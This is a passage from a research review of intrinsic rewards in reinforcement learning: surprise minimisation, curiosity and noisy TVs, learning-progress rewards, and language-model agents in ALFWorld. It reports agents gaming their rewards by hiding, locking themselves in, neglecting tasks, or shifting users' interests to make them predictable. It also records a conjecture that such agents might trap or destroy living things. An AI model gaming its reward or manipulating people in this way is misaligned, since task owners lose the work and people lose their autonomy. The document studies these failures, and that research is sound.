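| Atari: Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Atari: Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

(Berseth and colleagues also list the raw entropies, which give a gap of −6.1 for TakeCover. The sign is the same.)

The gap is only a rough guide. SMiRL removed more than twice as much entropy in Gravitar as in Tetris, but Gravitar still counts as stable because seeking novelty added even more. The gap also can't show how an agent lowered its entropy, since it could have hidden or made its surroundings more predictable. In Assault, which has the most negative gap, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen and was also good at shooting ships.

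Berseth and colleagues concede that in static environments SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies". Such a policy is a dark room if the agent has a task and neglects it. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in a maze where only the agent moves. The surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still, while a surprise-maximising agent learned to reach the goal. In another environment, butterflies moved at random and vanished when the agent touched them. The surprise-minimising agent caught them, because each catch made the environment more predictable, while the surprise-maximising agent avoided them.

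### Disorder that is out of sight

An environment can be full of disorder and still let an agent avoid observing it. The agent with the butterflies saw the whole map, so it couldn't avoid seeing them, but a robot with a camera can turn away from disorder.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a test with two rooms, one empty and one where coloured particles drift around. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle in view to stop it permanently. When the SMiRL density covered only what the agent saw, the agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

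Their remedy is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world, including the parts it can't see. A learned model keeps a belief about the hidden state, which becomes vaguer when a moving particle drifts out of view. The reward, which they call IC2, is

r = −KL(current belief ‖ average of the beliefs so far in the episode).

The agent earns the highest possible reward, zero, when its belief matches what it has believed all along. Moving particles keep changing the belief, but it settles if the agent finds and tags them.

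The belief model must first learn to represent the particles, because otherwise the agent can't be uncertain about them. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to visit states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differed, and used it only to collect data for the belief model.

An agent can also earn the formula's maximum of zero by sitting in the empty room with an equally vague belief at every step, because its belief then always matches its average. Rhinehart and colleagues' agents mostly didn't do this. They also tested a variant, the average of ln(average belief), which penalises vague beliefs as well as changing ones. It worked best with an added bonus for information gain.

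"Information is Power" tested the rewards in the two-room environment, a Doom arena and a 3D room with a bouncing box, with three training runs for each method. Without any task reward, IC2 agents stopped the particles, shot the monsters and froze the box. The variant with the information bonus also did well. Agents rewarded only for information gain found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. They had no reason to stop a particle, because they would then have nothing more to learn from it. In all three environments, though, the agent had an action that directly reduced the disorder (tagging, shooting or freezing), which made control unusually easy.

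### Combining the search for surprise with its avoidance

An opposing policy can also force an agent out of the quiet room. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns the SMiRL reward on what it observes. The Explore policy earns the negative of that reward, so it does best by leaving the body where the Control policy will observe surprising things.

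Their analysis explains why either drive alone gets stuck. If each observation can come from only one state, the entropy of the observations splits in two:

H(observations) = average entropy of what each state displays + H(states visited).

An agent that minimises this stays in the state whose display varies least, which Fickinger and colleagues define as a dark room. An agent that maximises it spends most of its time in front of the noisiest display, the noisy TV. In the game, the Control policy always retreats to a dark room, so the first term becomes a constant and the Explore policy can gain only by varying where the retreat happens. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the two policies together then come within T steps of every state. The proof assumes that the agent can reach a dark room with certainty in exactly T steps from anywhere, so it applies only to environments with dark rooms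 throughout.

They tested this in a grid world with four rooms, some of them empty and some with flashing lights. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall, while the pair of policies visited all four rooms over the course of training. In a similar environment with a switch that stopped the lights, SMiRL learned to press it about as often as the pair did. So the same reward produced withdrawal in one layout and control in another. (The curves show the best three of six training runs for each method, so they are best cases.)

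Competition also taught the agent to withdraw more skilfully, by controlling its surroundings. In an environment with one noisy room and one dark room, the Control policy first learned to go to the dark room. The Explore policy learned to walk back out and get as far from the door as it could. The Control policy then learned to shut the door and lock the agent inside.

Hugessen and colleagues have a single agent choose between the two drives. At the start of each episode, a multi-armed bandit (an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best) decides whether the agent will earn reward for surprise or for avoiding it. The bandit's own reward is the relative difference in entropy from a random agent:

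f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random).

The idea is that a random agent has no control over its entropy, so a large difference from that agent's entropy, in either direction, is a sign of control. The bandit converged on seeking surprise in the maze and avoiding it in Tetris. It also converged on avoiding surprise on a large map with butterflies, where the agent caught more than half of them without being rewarded for it.

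On a small map, the bandit instead selected surprise-seeking, and the agent learned to avoid the butterflies. Catching and avoiding them were about equally hard there, and both changed the entropy by roughly the same amount. The bandit also selected surprise-seeking on the large map when it was crowded. A random agent on a crowded map already catches many butterflies by accident, so a trained agent changes the entropy more by avoiding them than by catching them. The bandit worked as designed, but its selection led the agent to do the opposite of the task. In several simplified Atari games, entropy had little connection to the score in either direction.

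Results for a single game can conflict too. In Atari's Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL did well because surprise was lower when the player wasn't hit. In Hugessen and colleagues' experiment, the surprise-minimising agent scored zero. The two groups used different training algorithms and set-ups, so knowing the environment and the general form of the reward isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

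### When people are what the agent predicts

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent with this sort of reward, if deployed without safeguards among living things, might learn to trap or destroy them to remove its uncertainty about them. They add that it might cooperate if that kept uncertainty lower. This is a conjecture, and their experiments included only particles, boxes and simulated monsters.

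*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes a milder case, a simulated agent that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who shift their energy use in response. The agent's main reward was for lowering the building's energy bill, and a SMiRL bonus rewarded it for making the workers' consumption more alike from day to day. With a weight of 0.12 on the bonus, the agent learned a policy that lowered the bill just as much in about half the training time (roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000), and consumption became steadier. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it ended up worse than with no bonus. The agent achieved much of the steadiness by pushing consumption into the period just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting peaks would be bad for the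 grid if many buildings did the same, but neither reward included effects on the grid.

Forecasters can influence people through their forecasts alone. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example, the forecaster can't switch to an easier question, so it can become more certain only by influencing the depositors. However, the example assumes that the forecaster maximises its score by taking into account how its forecasts change the outcome. Developers usually train predictors to reduce the error on each training example, and the bank run example doesn't show whether such training would lead a predictor to influence people in this way.

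Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this question experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts. An incentive to cause a shift exists if the shift would improve the algorithm's score. They call the incentive hidden if the algorithm would not learn to exploit it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

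In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast is zero for both. But if the learner's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Forecasting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now, but removes the first number's whole variance from the expected error at the next step. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same trade of a small loss of accuracy for a larger gain in certainty.

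In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

Ordinary training passed both tests, and learners almost never exploited the incentives. Population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates, trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Adding it led learners in large populations to exploit the incentives often, though the loss and the rewards had not changed. Selection compares learners after several steps, by which time those that did worse at first by exploiting the incentives have gained the benefit.

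This happened even when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated the step before, which tends to raise its current reward, so selection favours it. The same correlation can mislead a single agent trained without a population. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time although it was meant to maximise only its immediate reward.

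Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes the future more predictable, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, with some exceptions. With ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

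They then built a toy news recommender, which predicts which kind of article a user will click and shows that kind at the top. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Like the agent with the lamp, the recommender can therefore become more accurate in two ways, by losing the users who are hard to predict or by changing what the remaining users want. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Recommenders that were less than 60% accurate caused less shift with population-based training than without it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors exploited the incentive. Context swapping didn't work well here.

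The two tests and the toy recommender show that changing only the training method can lead a predictor to exploit its influence. Krueger and colleagues suggest that such incentives could contribute to filter bubbles and the spread of fake news, but their simulation can't establish this because they wrote the rules for how the simulated readers change. Testing the suggestion would require measuring how real readers' interests change under recommenders that differ only in how they were trained.

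## How do curiosity rewards fail, and does rewarding learning progress avoid both traps?

An agent with an error reward gets rewarded for wrong predictions, so it has no reason to stay in a dark room. After a few looks at a blank wall, it predicts the wall perfectly and gets no more reward there. But a prediction can be wrong either because the agent has not yet learned how something works or because the thing is random. Learning ends the reward only in the first case, so the agent can keep getting rewarded indefinitely for watching something random.

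### Learning what to ignore

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, a widely used reward for prediction error. The paper starts with the example of an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze and has to predict every pixel of its next image. Each leaf's position is too hard to predict, so the error stays high and the agent stays curious, even though the leaves don't affect it.

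Pathak and colleagues sort the things that can change an observation into three groups. The agent controls some of them. Others it can't control, but they can affect it, such as a vehicle that somebody else drives. The rest, like the leaves, it neither controls nor needs to care about. A curious agent should predict everything except the last group, but nobody tells it which things belong there. The module learns this from the agent's own actions, using three neural networks:

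1. An encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.

The reward is the forward model's squared error,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is what the encoder makes of the next observation, and η sets the scale.

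The inverse model shapes the features. The position of a leaf doesn't help predict whether the agent turned left, so the encoder isn't trained to record leaves, and they produce no error and no reward. The inverse model also prevents a form of the dark-room problem inside the network. If the encoder were trained only on the forward model's error, it could make every prediction correct by giving all observations the same features.

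Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. With the vest 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity failed and the curious agent always succeeded. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in only 66% of runs. When white noise covered 40% of the agent's view in the 270-step task, the curious agent still scored perfectly, but a version that predicted pixels struggled, though it had solved the maze without the noise.

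The encoder may also drop something that matters a great deal to the agent, such as another person's vehicle, because it carries no information about the agent's last action. Things that the agent controls but can't predict, such as a die it can throw, cause a worse problem.

### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents only on rewards for prediction error in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. Agents that used the inverse model's features scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues also pointed out that an agent with a perfect model still earns an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will seek out whatever is most random.

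Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this happen in the games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent starts in a 3D maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from the room with the goal. It can move forward, look 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 at the goal. Without curiosity, an agent didn't find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This noisy TV had until then been mainly a thought experiment. Learning slowed drastically, both with the inverse model's features and with features from a random, untrained network.

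The inverse model's features protected the agent from white noise in Doom because that noise changed regardless of what the agent did. Here the picture changes when the agent presses the remote control, so the inverse model can use the change to infer the agent's action, and training encourages the encoder to record the change.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this behaviour to procrastination and write that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the TV for ever. Burda and colleagues, however, note that agents in the experiment sometimes did learn to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

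Agents also procrastinated in mazes without a planted television. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in mazes from DeepMind Lab, where the standard set of actions includes firing a laser-like gadget. Agents with the curiosity module fired at the walls until they ran out of ammunition. In a maze with no task reward, they scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, while agents with no reward of any kind scored 191. Removing the gadget hardly helped, as the curious agents then scored 87 and the agents with no reward scored 217. From videos, Savinov and colleagues guessed that the curious agents now stayed close to textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most.

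Their own remedy compares the current observation with past ones instead of predicting the next. The agent keeps a memory of the episode, and a neural network judges whether the agent could get from any remembered observation to the current one in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus only if the network judges that it couldn't. The view after firing a shot or changing the channel is one step from the view before, so it earns little. This agent scored 475 in the maze without rewards.

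Noise can also do harm without making an agent curious. When Savinov and colleagues filled a quarter of the agent's view with changing noise, the task score of agents with the curiosity module fell from 23.8 to 7.7. Agents with no curiosity bonus also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6, so much of the damage must have come from the images being harder to learn from. Burda and colleagues' maze can't separate this effect from distraction by curiosity, because the agent without curiosity never reached the goal even when there was no TV.

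### Randomness and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if no amount of data would. A curious agent should look for epistemic uncertainty. But it can't tell the two apart from the size of its first prediction error, because a coin flip and an unfamiliar but learnable machine can both produce an error of 0.5.

Some errors fit neither description well. The agents with the gadget could not predict what a shot would do to the wall. Savinov and Lillicrap think the result is predictable in theory, but only with a deeper knowledge of physics than such an agent has. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, true randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and a training process that fails to find the best predictions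 the model could make. What counts as a noisy TV therefore depends on the learner, because a better agent might learn to predict the wall and stop being rewarded for shooting it.

### Asking a question that has an answer

Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation (RND) to avoid randomness by changing what the agent predicts. A target network with fixed random weights turns the observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, is trained to output the same list from the same observation. The reward is the squared difference between the two lists. The target always gives the same output for the same image, and the predictor can in principle match it, so the prediction error should come mainly from images unlike those the predictor has trained on.

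If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image, nothing would seem new. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a few examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as they added more of them to the training set, so training on zeros had not taught it to copy the target on every image.

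They then tested RND on Atari games with "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors about the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway it could never tell whether one more step would take it through. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 8,152 for one with RND. Under RND the doorway loses its appeal, because both rooms soon become familiar and the predictor doesn't have to say which one comes next. (In Gravitar and Solaris, RND made little difference.)

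This works when the outcomes are random but familiar. White noise is harder because every frame is new to the predictor. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carried the TV and could watch it at any time, and the RND reward was highest when the agent watched it.

RND agents also repeatedly put themselves in danger. Once they had collected the points they knew how to get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or slipped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states remain novel because they are hard to reach, and so are rare in the agent's experience. RND also gave little help with long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but the curiosity reward for saving them was too small to make up for the points it lost.

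### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, kept the error reward but estimated how much of the error was noise. Their network predicts each part of the next state and also the variance of its own error. The reward, averaged over all parts of the state, is

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η σ̂²

where ŝ′ is the prediction, σ̂² is the estimated variance and η sets how much of it to subtract. To stop the network from excusing every mistake as noise, the training loss charges for large variances:

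loss = (s′ − ŝ′)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) ln σ̂².

A bigger σ̂² makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. If η is also 1, the subtraction cancels the average squared error in front of a noisy TV, so the average reward is zero.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the new reward on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new reward became equal for both. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, the two rewards worked about equally well until they added a TV that the agent could operate. After that, only the agent with the new reward explored much of the world.

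This method can fail if the network learns the size of its errors too quickly or too slowly. The network estimates the variance from its own errors, and early in training some of those errors come from what it hasn't learned yet. If it learns their size before it learns to predict, it subtracts this reducible error along with the noise, and the agent stops exploring something it could have learned. If it learns their size slowly, the agent gets high rewards for watching the TV in the meantime.

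Later tests suggest that the delay matters. Hou, An and Du (2025) repeated the digit experiment in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and found that the noise-subtracting reward took about 400 steps to reach zero for both kinds of pair, and that the two kinds earned different amounts until then.

### Rewarding the fall in error

The alternative is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error over time, rather than the size of the error. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the error reward in one 1991 paper and, in another, described the problem randomness causes for it and suggested rewarding errors that shrink over time. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner took up learning progress in 2007, in work on how machines could develop by themselves.

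In a made-up example, an agent can visit a dark room, a noisy TV or a device that it can learn to operate. Its prediction error is always 0 in the dark room and always 0.5 at the TV. At the device, the errors on the first ten visits are 0.50, 0.40, 0.32, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, and stay at 0.10 after that. The accuracy reward is 1 minus the error, the error reward is the error itself, and the progress reward is the error on the previous visit minus the error on this one.

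| Reward | Dark room | Noisy TV | Device | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, total for the first ten visits | 10 | 5 | 7.67 | Dark room |
| Error, total for the first ten visits | 0 | 5 | 2.33 | Noisy TV |
| Progress, total for the first ten visits | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Device |
| Accuracy, each later visit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Dark room |
| Error, each later visit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Noisy TV |
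| Progress, each later visit | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Only the progress reward leads the agent to the device. The total reward is small. The intermediate errors cancel, so it equals the first error minus the last, however long the agent stays. An agent therefore can't build up a progress reward by staying in front of a wall for 50 steps, as it can with an accuracy reward.

Once the agent has learned the device, the progress reward is zero everywhere. The agent then has no incentive to seek out or leave the dark room or the TV, so its behavior depends on the task reward, if it has found any.

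### From the idea to an algorithm

For a long time progress was too hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it, and the RND paper a year later called existing methods expensive and hard to scale. The obvious method is to save a copy of the model before each update and run the old and new versions on the same observation. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate what the old error would have been. Their algorithm, Learning Progress Monitoring, works like this:

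1. The agent acts. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the code computes ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The code stores the transition for training the dynamics model, and puts ε in a queue of fixed length for training the error model.
3. The reward is r = g(o, a) − ε. Here g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the average ε for this observation and action before the last update of the dynamics model. The reward is zero until the queue is full.
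4. The policy learns from the task reward plus β times r.
5. Every N steps, both networks train on what the code has stored, and the cycle starts again.

The old and new models predict a noisy TV equally badly, so the average reward there is zero. Because ε is a logarithm, the reward depends on proportional improvement. Halving the error gives a reward of 0.69 whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Even a blank wall could therefore produce reward for a while, since a network can keep shrinking a tiny error without reaching zero. But in Hou and colleagues' version of the digit experiment, the reward reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps.

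Hou and colleagues also relate the reward to information gain about the right model of the environment. If the noise is Gaussian and a few other assumptions hold, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem states a lower bound, which doesn't guarantee that the model learns more where the reward is higher. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent thought possible, whereas the algorithm averages the past errors of a single network.

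### How well it works

In one test, Hou and colleagues used MountainCar, a simple control task, but removed the usual rewards and placed three reward points at random. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible states that agents visited, averaged over five runs, for five of the seven rewards they compared.

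| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in the inverse model's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Pathak and colleagues' features did very well except when the agent could make noise itself, as in the maze with the television. Disagreement held up much better, because models that have seen enough of the same noise all predict its average and so stop disagreeing about it. The progress reward beat disagreement in the noisy version, but its result had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so the lead is uncertain. Without noise, four of the other six rewards beat the progress reward.

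Results were similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, agents given a bonus for novelty within the episode visited the most places, 1,276, compared with about 1,269 for the progress reward, a figure calculated from the average that Hou and colleagues report across the three conditions. The progress reward did best in both noisy conditions, with 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph appeared whenever the agent stood idle.

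The progress reward had the best score in four of six cases, which were three Atari games with and without an idle action that showed random photographs. In Space Invaders, adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9%, while the method that did best on the unaltered game lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the progress reward earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while rival methods needed at least 40 million.

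These are good results for noisy environments, though they come from a single research group. They give much less reason to use a progress reward in environments without noise.

Researchers have also applied curiosity to language models. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a method called CDE, which computes a reward from perplexity (how improbable the model finds a text) and from disagreement among several critics, networks that estimate how much reward to expect. Like other measures of surprise, perplexity can be high because a text is new or because it is arbitrary. The phone agent in the same work uses curiosity only as a trigger. When it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and writes itself a card about the app. None of these signals measures learning progress, which experimenters have also tried as a reward for language-model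 agents.

### Are the two traps mirror images?

If both rewards use surprise, the curiosity reward is the prediction reward with its sign reversed. Some of the surprise-minimising SMiRL agents died as soon as they could, because a new episode returned them to a familiar start. Burda and colleagues' curious agents avoided dying because the start was familiar. Both traps keep the agent from practising its task.

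Suppose we could perfectly subtract the error that learning can never remove, which is 0 in the dark room, 0.5 at the TV and 0.1 at the device. On the agent's first visit, the remaining errors would be 0, 0 and 0.4. Rewarding the remaining error would produce useful curiosity, because it would send the agent to the device, where it still has something to learn. An accuracy reward based on the same numbers would send the agent to the dark room or the TV, because it would still steer the agent away from whatever it hasn't learned.

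Training an agent to ignore unpredictable details, such as leaves moving in the wind, also has opposite effects depending on the reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error stops earning reward for the leaves once its features omit them. With the same features, an agent rewarded for accuracy can predict perfectly in front of a windblown tree, so it has another place where it can stay and collect reward.

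The traps also arise under different conditions. An environment without randomness has no noisy TV, because a good enough learner eventually stops earning an error reward anywhere in it. The same environment may have many dark rooms, because the agent can often keep things still by doing nothing. Agents probably come across dark rooms by accident more easily, since they can stand still or repeat a useless action in most environments. But the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge and the gadget in DeepMind Lab show that noisy TVs also occur where nobody added them deliberately.

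### Where progress rewards run into trouble

Progress is the difference between two errors, and each error can be noisy. Suppose that the TV in the example produces an error of 0 or 1 at random instead of a steady 0.5. The change in error from one visit to the next is then −1, 0 or 1. It averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.71, while the reward for progress on the device is only about 0.04 per visit. The designer could reduce the noise by comparing averages over many visits, but each average would have to cover 200 visits to bring the standard deviation down to 0.05. The agent learns the device in ten visits, so most of each average would come from visits when it had nothing left to learn.

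Hou and colleagues' error model averages the old error but not the new one. In this example, it would lower the standard deviation only to 0.5. They prove that without the averaging, the reward can be negative even when the model has learned something. Counting only improvements would remove the negative rewards, but it would again reward the agent for watching the noisy TV. A quarter of visits to the TV would produce an apparent improvement of 1, for an average reward of 0.25, about six times the reward from the device.

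A progress reward also runs out in places the agent has learned, as error rewards do. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone and then moved it to the third. It covered an average distance of 319 at first, but only 97.5 after more curiosity-only training on that level. It had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and had already learned everything before it, so it earned almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A progress reward would leave an agent in the same position, though the reward can recover if the agent gets through by luck. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues' reward faded as exploration slowed, then jumped when the agent entered a new region at about 20 million steps.

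Forgetting could make the reward last longer than it should. A neural network may get worse at predicting the device while the agent is elsewhere. If the code only compares the model's errors just before and after the latest update, it may never subtract a penalty for forgetting, and the agent could then be rewarded twice for the same progress.

Finally, an agent can make progress at learning something that is useless for its task. A kitchen robot could steadily improve at predicting the neighbour's piano practice. If the neighbour kept learning new pieces, the robot's reward would never run out, and it might never wash the dishes. Exploring often earns points in games, but Burda and colleagues found that curious agents did worse than random ones in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and that in Pong they kept the ball in play instead of trying to win. Those agents were rewarded for prediction error,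 but rewarding learning progress instead would not identify which predictions matter for the task. A designer could reward progress only on chosen predictions, such as where the mugs are, but would then have to know in advance which ones the task needs.

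## What happened when language-model agents were paid to predict their next observation?

The agents in the experiments so far mostly saw images or small grids. Wang instead trained language models, which read a description of a room and type what to do next. Wang rewarded them for predicting accurately as well as for doing the task, and they ended up in a dark room at every model size.

### A house made of text

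The main test environment is ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores described in the discussion of sparse rewards. A chore might be to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The agent types a command such as "open fridge 1", and the simulation returns a sentence or two about what the agent now sees. The agent has 50 steps to complete the chore, which earns a reward of 10, and it loses 0.1 for each invalid command.

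Wang used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Along with each command, the agent had to write a short forecast of its next observation, covering where the agent would be, whether it would see any objects, and the state of the container in question, such as open or closed. Wang used fixed rules to compare the forecast with the next observation and score its accuracy from 0 to 1. Wang also recorded how well the agents could list the objects they were about to see, but didn't reward them for it.

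The prediction reward at each step was

0.1 × (accuracy at this step − accuracy at the previous step).

Wang's reward resembles the learning-progress rewards that Hou and colleagues tested, but a progress reward compares an older model with a newer one on the same prediction, while Wang's compares two predictions about different moments. An agent can therefore earn reward by moving from a moment that is hard to predict to one that is easy, without having learned anything.

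The difference form keeps the total reward small. Suppose an agent's accuracy over four steps is 0.3, 1, 0.7 and 1. Its rewards, each a tenth of the change in accuracy, are 0.07, −0.03 and 0.03, which add up to 0.07. The middle values cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last accuracy. Over a whole episode it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, however long the agent stays in one place. In the earlier made-up example, an agent facing a blank wall could collect 5 over 50 steps. Here it can collect at most 0.1, while completing the chore earns 10, so on paper the reward is very safe.

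Wang trained each agent for 150 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt at a chore against the other attempts at the same chore. At each step, the agent made four attempts at each of eight chores. Every five steps, Wang tested the agent on 32 episodes. Wang trained baseline agents the same way but without the prediction reward. After training, Wang tested the main agents on 140 chores.

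### The course of a collapse

The table gives the main run at each size. The last column shows how the baseline agent of the same size did on the 140 chores.

| Model | Highest early success rate | Decline begins | First test with no successes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No clear rise | Step 15–20 | Step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% at step 25 | About step 45 | Step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% at step 20 | About step 48 | Step 65 | 45.0% |

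At first, the two larger models each did better than their baselines had at the same stage of training, for at least two tests in a row. Success then fell and didn't recover. By the end, the forecasts were 100% accurate, every episode ran to the full 50 steps, and the agents completed no chores. On the 140-chore test, the 1.7B and 8B agents failed every time and the 4B agent succeeded once. None completed a chore in a further test set in unfamiliar rooms.

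The first version of the preprint took the early rise as evidence that the reward helps until the agent learns to exploit it. This seemed more plausible at the time because the 8B baseline had averaged only 32.8% in its last six small tests, well below the 40.6% peak. The same baseline scored 45.0% when tested on 140 chores. A test of 32 episodes can easily be off by 9 percentage points, and luck tends to inflate the highest score from many such tests. The later version says only that the agents improved early on, and notes that neither peak beat the baseline's final score. The reward may have sped up early learning, but there is no sign that it helped the agents perform better than they eventually would have without it.

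Wang kept training the 1.7B agent for 120 steps after its success rate had reached zero, and it never recovered. The end point is therefore an absorbing state, meaning behaviour from which further training does not recover the policy. At all three sizes, the entropy of the agents' word choices fell before the collapse and rose again afterwards, so the agents had not simply become rigid in what they wrote.

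The total reward also fell. At its peak, the 4B agent completed about a third of its chores, for a reward of roughly 3.4 per episode. It lost nearly all of that, and even perfect forecasting could add no more than 0.1. The agents in the dark room received almost no reward, because the change in accuracy from one step to the next is zero once accuracy stays at 1. The break-even calculation for parking at a wall therefore can't explain these collapses, since it assumes that the agent ends up where the total reward is highest. Wang traces them to the way GRPO rescales rewards before using them.

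### Which model collapses first

The 8B agent reached zero success at step 65, before the 4B agent did at step 85. Before the runs finished, Wang had registered a prediction that weaker models would collapse earlier and the 8B model last, and Wang counts it as falsified. The prediction seems reasonable, since a stronger model should learn the chores sooner and lose more by giving them up.

In Wang's replacement account, an agent collapses early if it becomes predictable before it gets good at the chores. The 1.7B model collapses early because the three features are easy to forecast and the chores are hard for it. The 8B model learns the chores faster than a small model does, but it also learns faster how to make its forecasts come true, so greater capability doesn't reliably delay a collapse.

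The account is plausible, but the runs give it little support. It was proposed after the results were known, and with two speeds to adjust, it could have fitted almost any order. The order is also uncertain. A second run of the 4B model, which differed only in its random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), first reached zero success at about step 55, earlier than the 8B run. Further 4B runs, in which Wang changed the number of attempts per chore, reached zero at steps 80 and 135. With this much variation, one run of the 8B model can't show whether it tends to collapse before or after the 4B model.

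The answer also depends on what counts as the start of a collapse. If it is the step at which success began to decline, the order was 1.7B, 4B, 8B, as Wang had originally predicted. But the models were tested only every five steps, which is too seldom to separate the 4B model's decline at step 45 from the 8B model's at step 48. The first version of the preprint said the 8B model collapsed at step 48, while the later version says its decline began then. The safest conclusion is that all three sizes collapsed and the smallest collapsed first. A proper test of the race would need several runs at each size, measuring how quickly accuracy and success rise in each run.

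### Well behaved and useless

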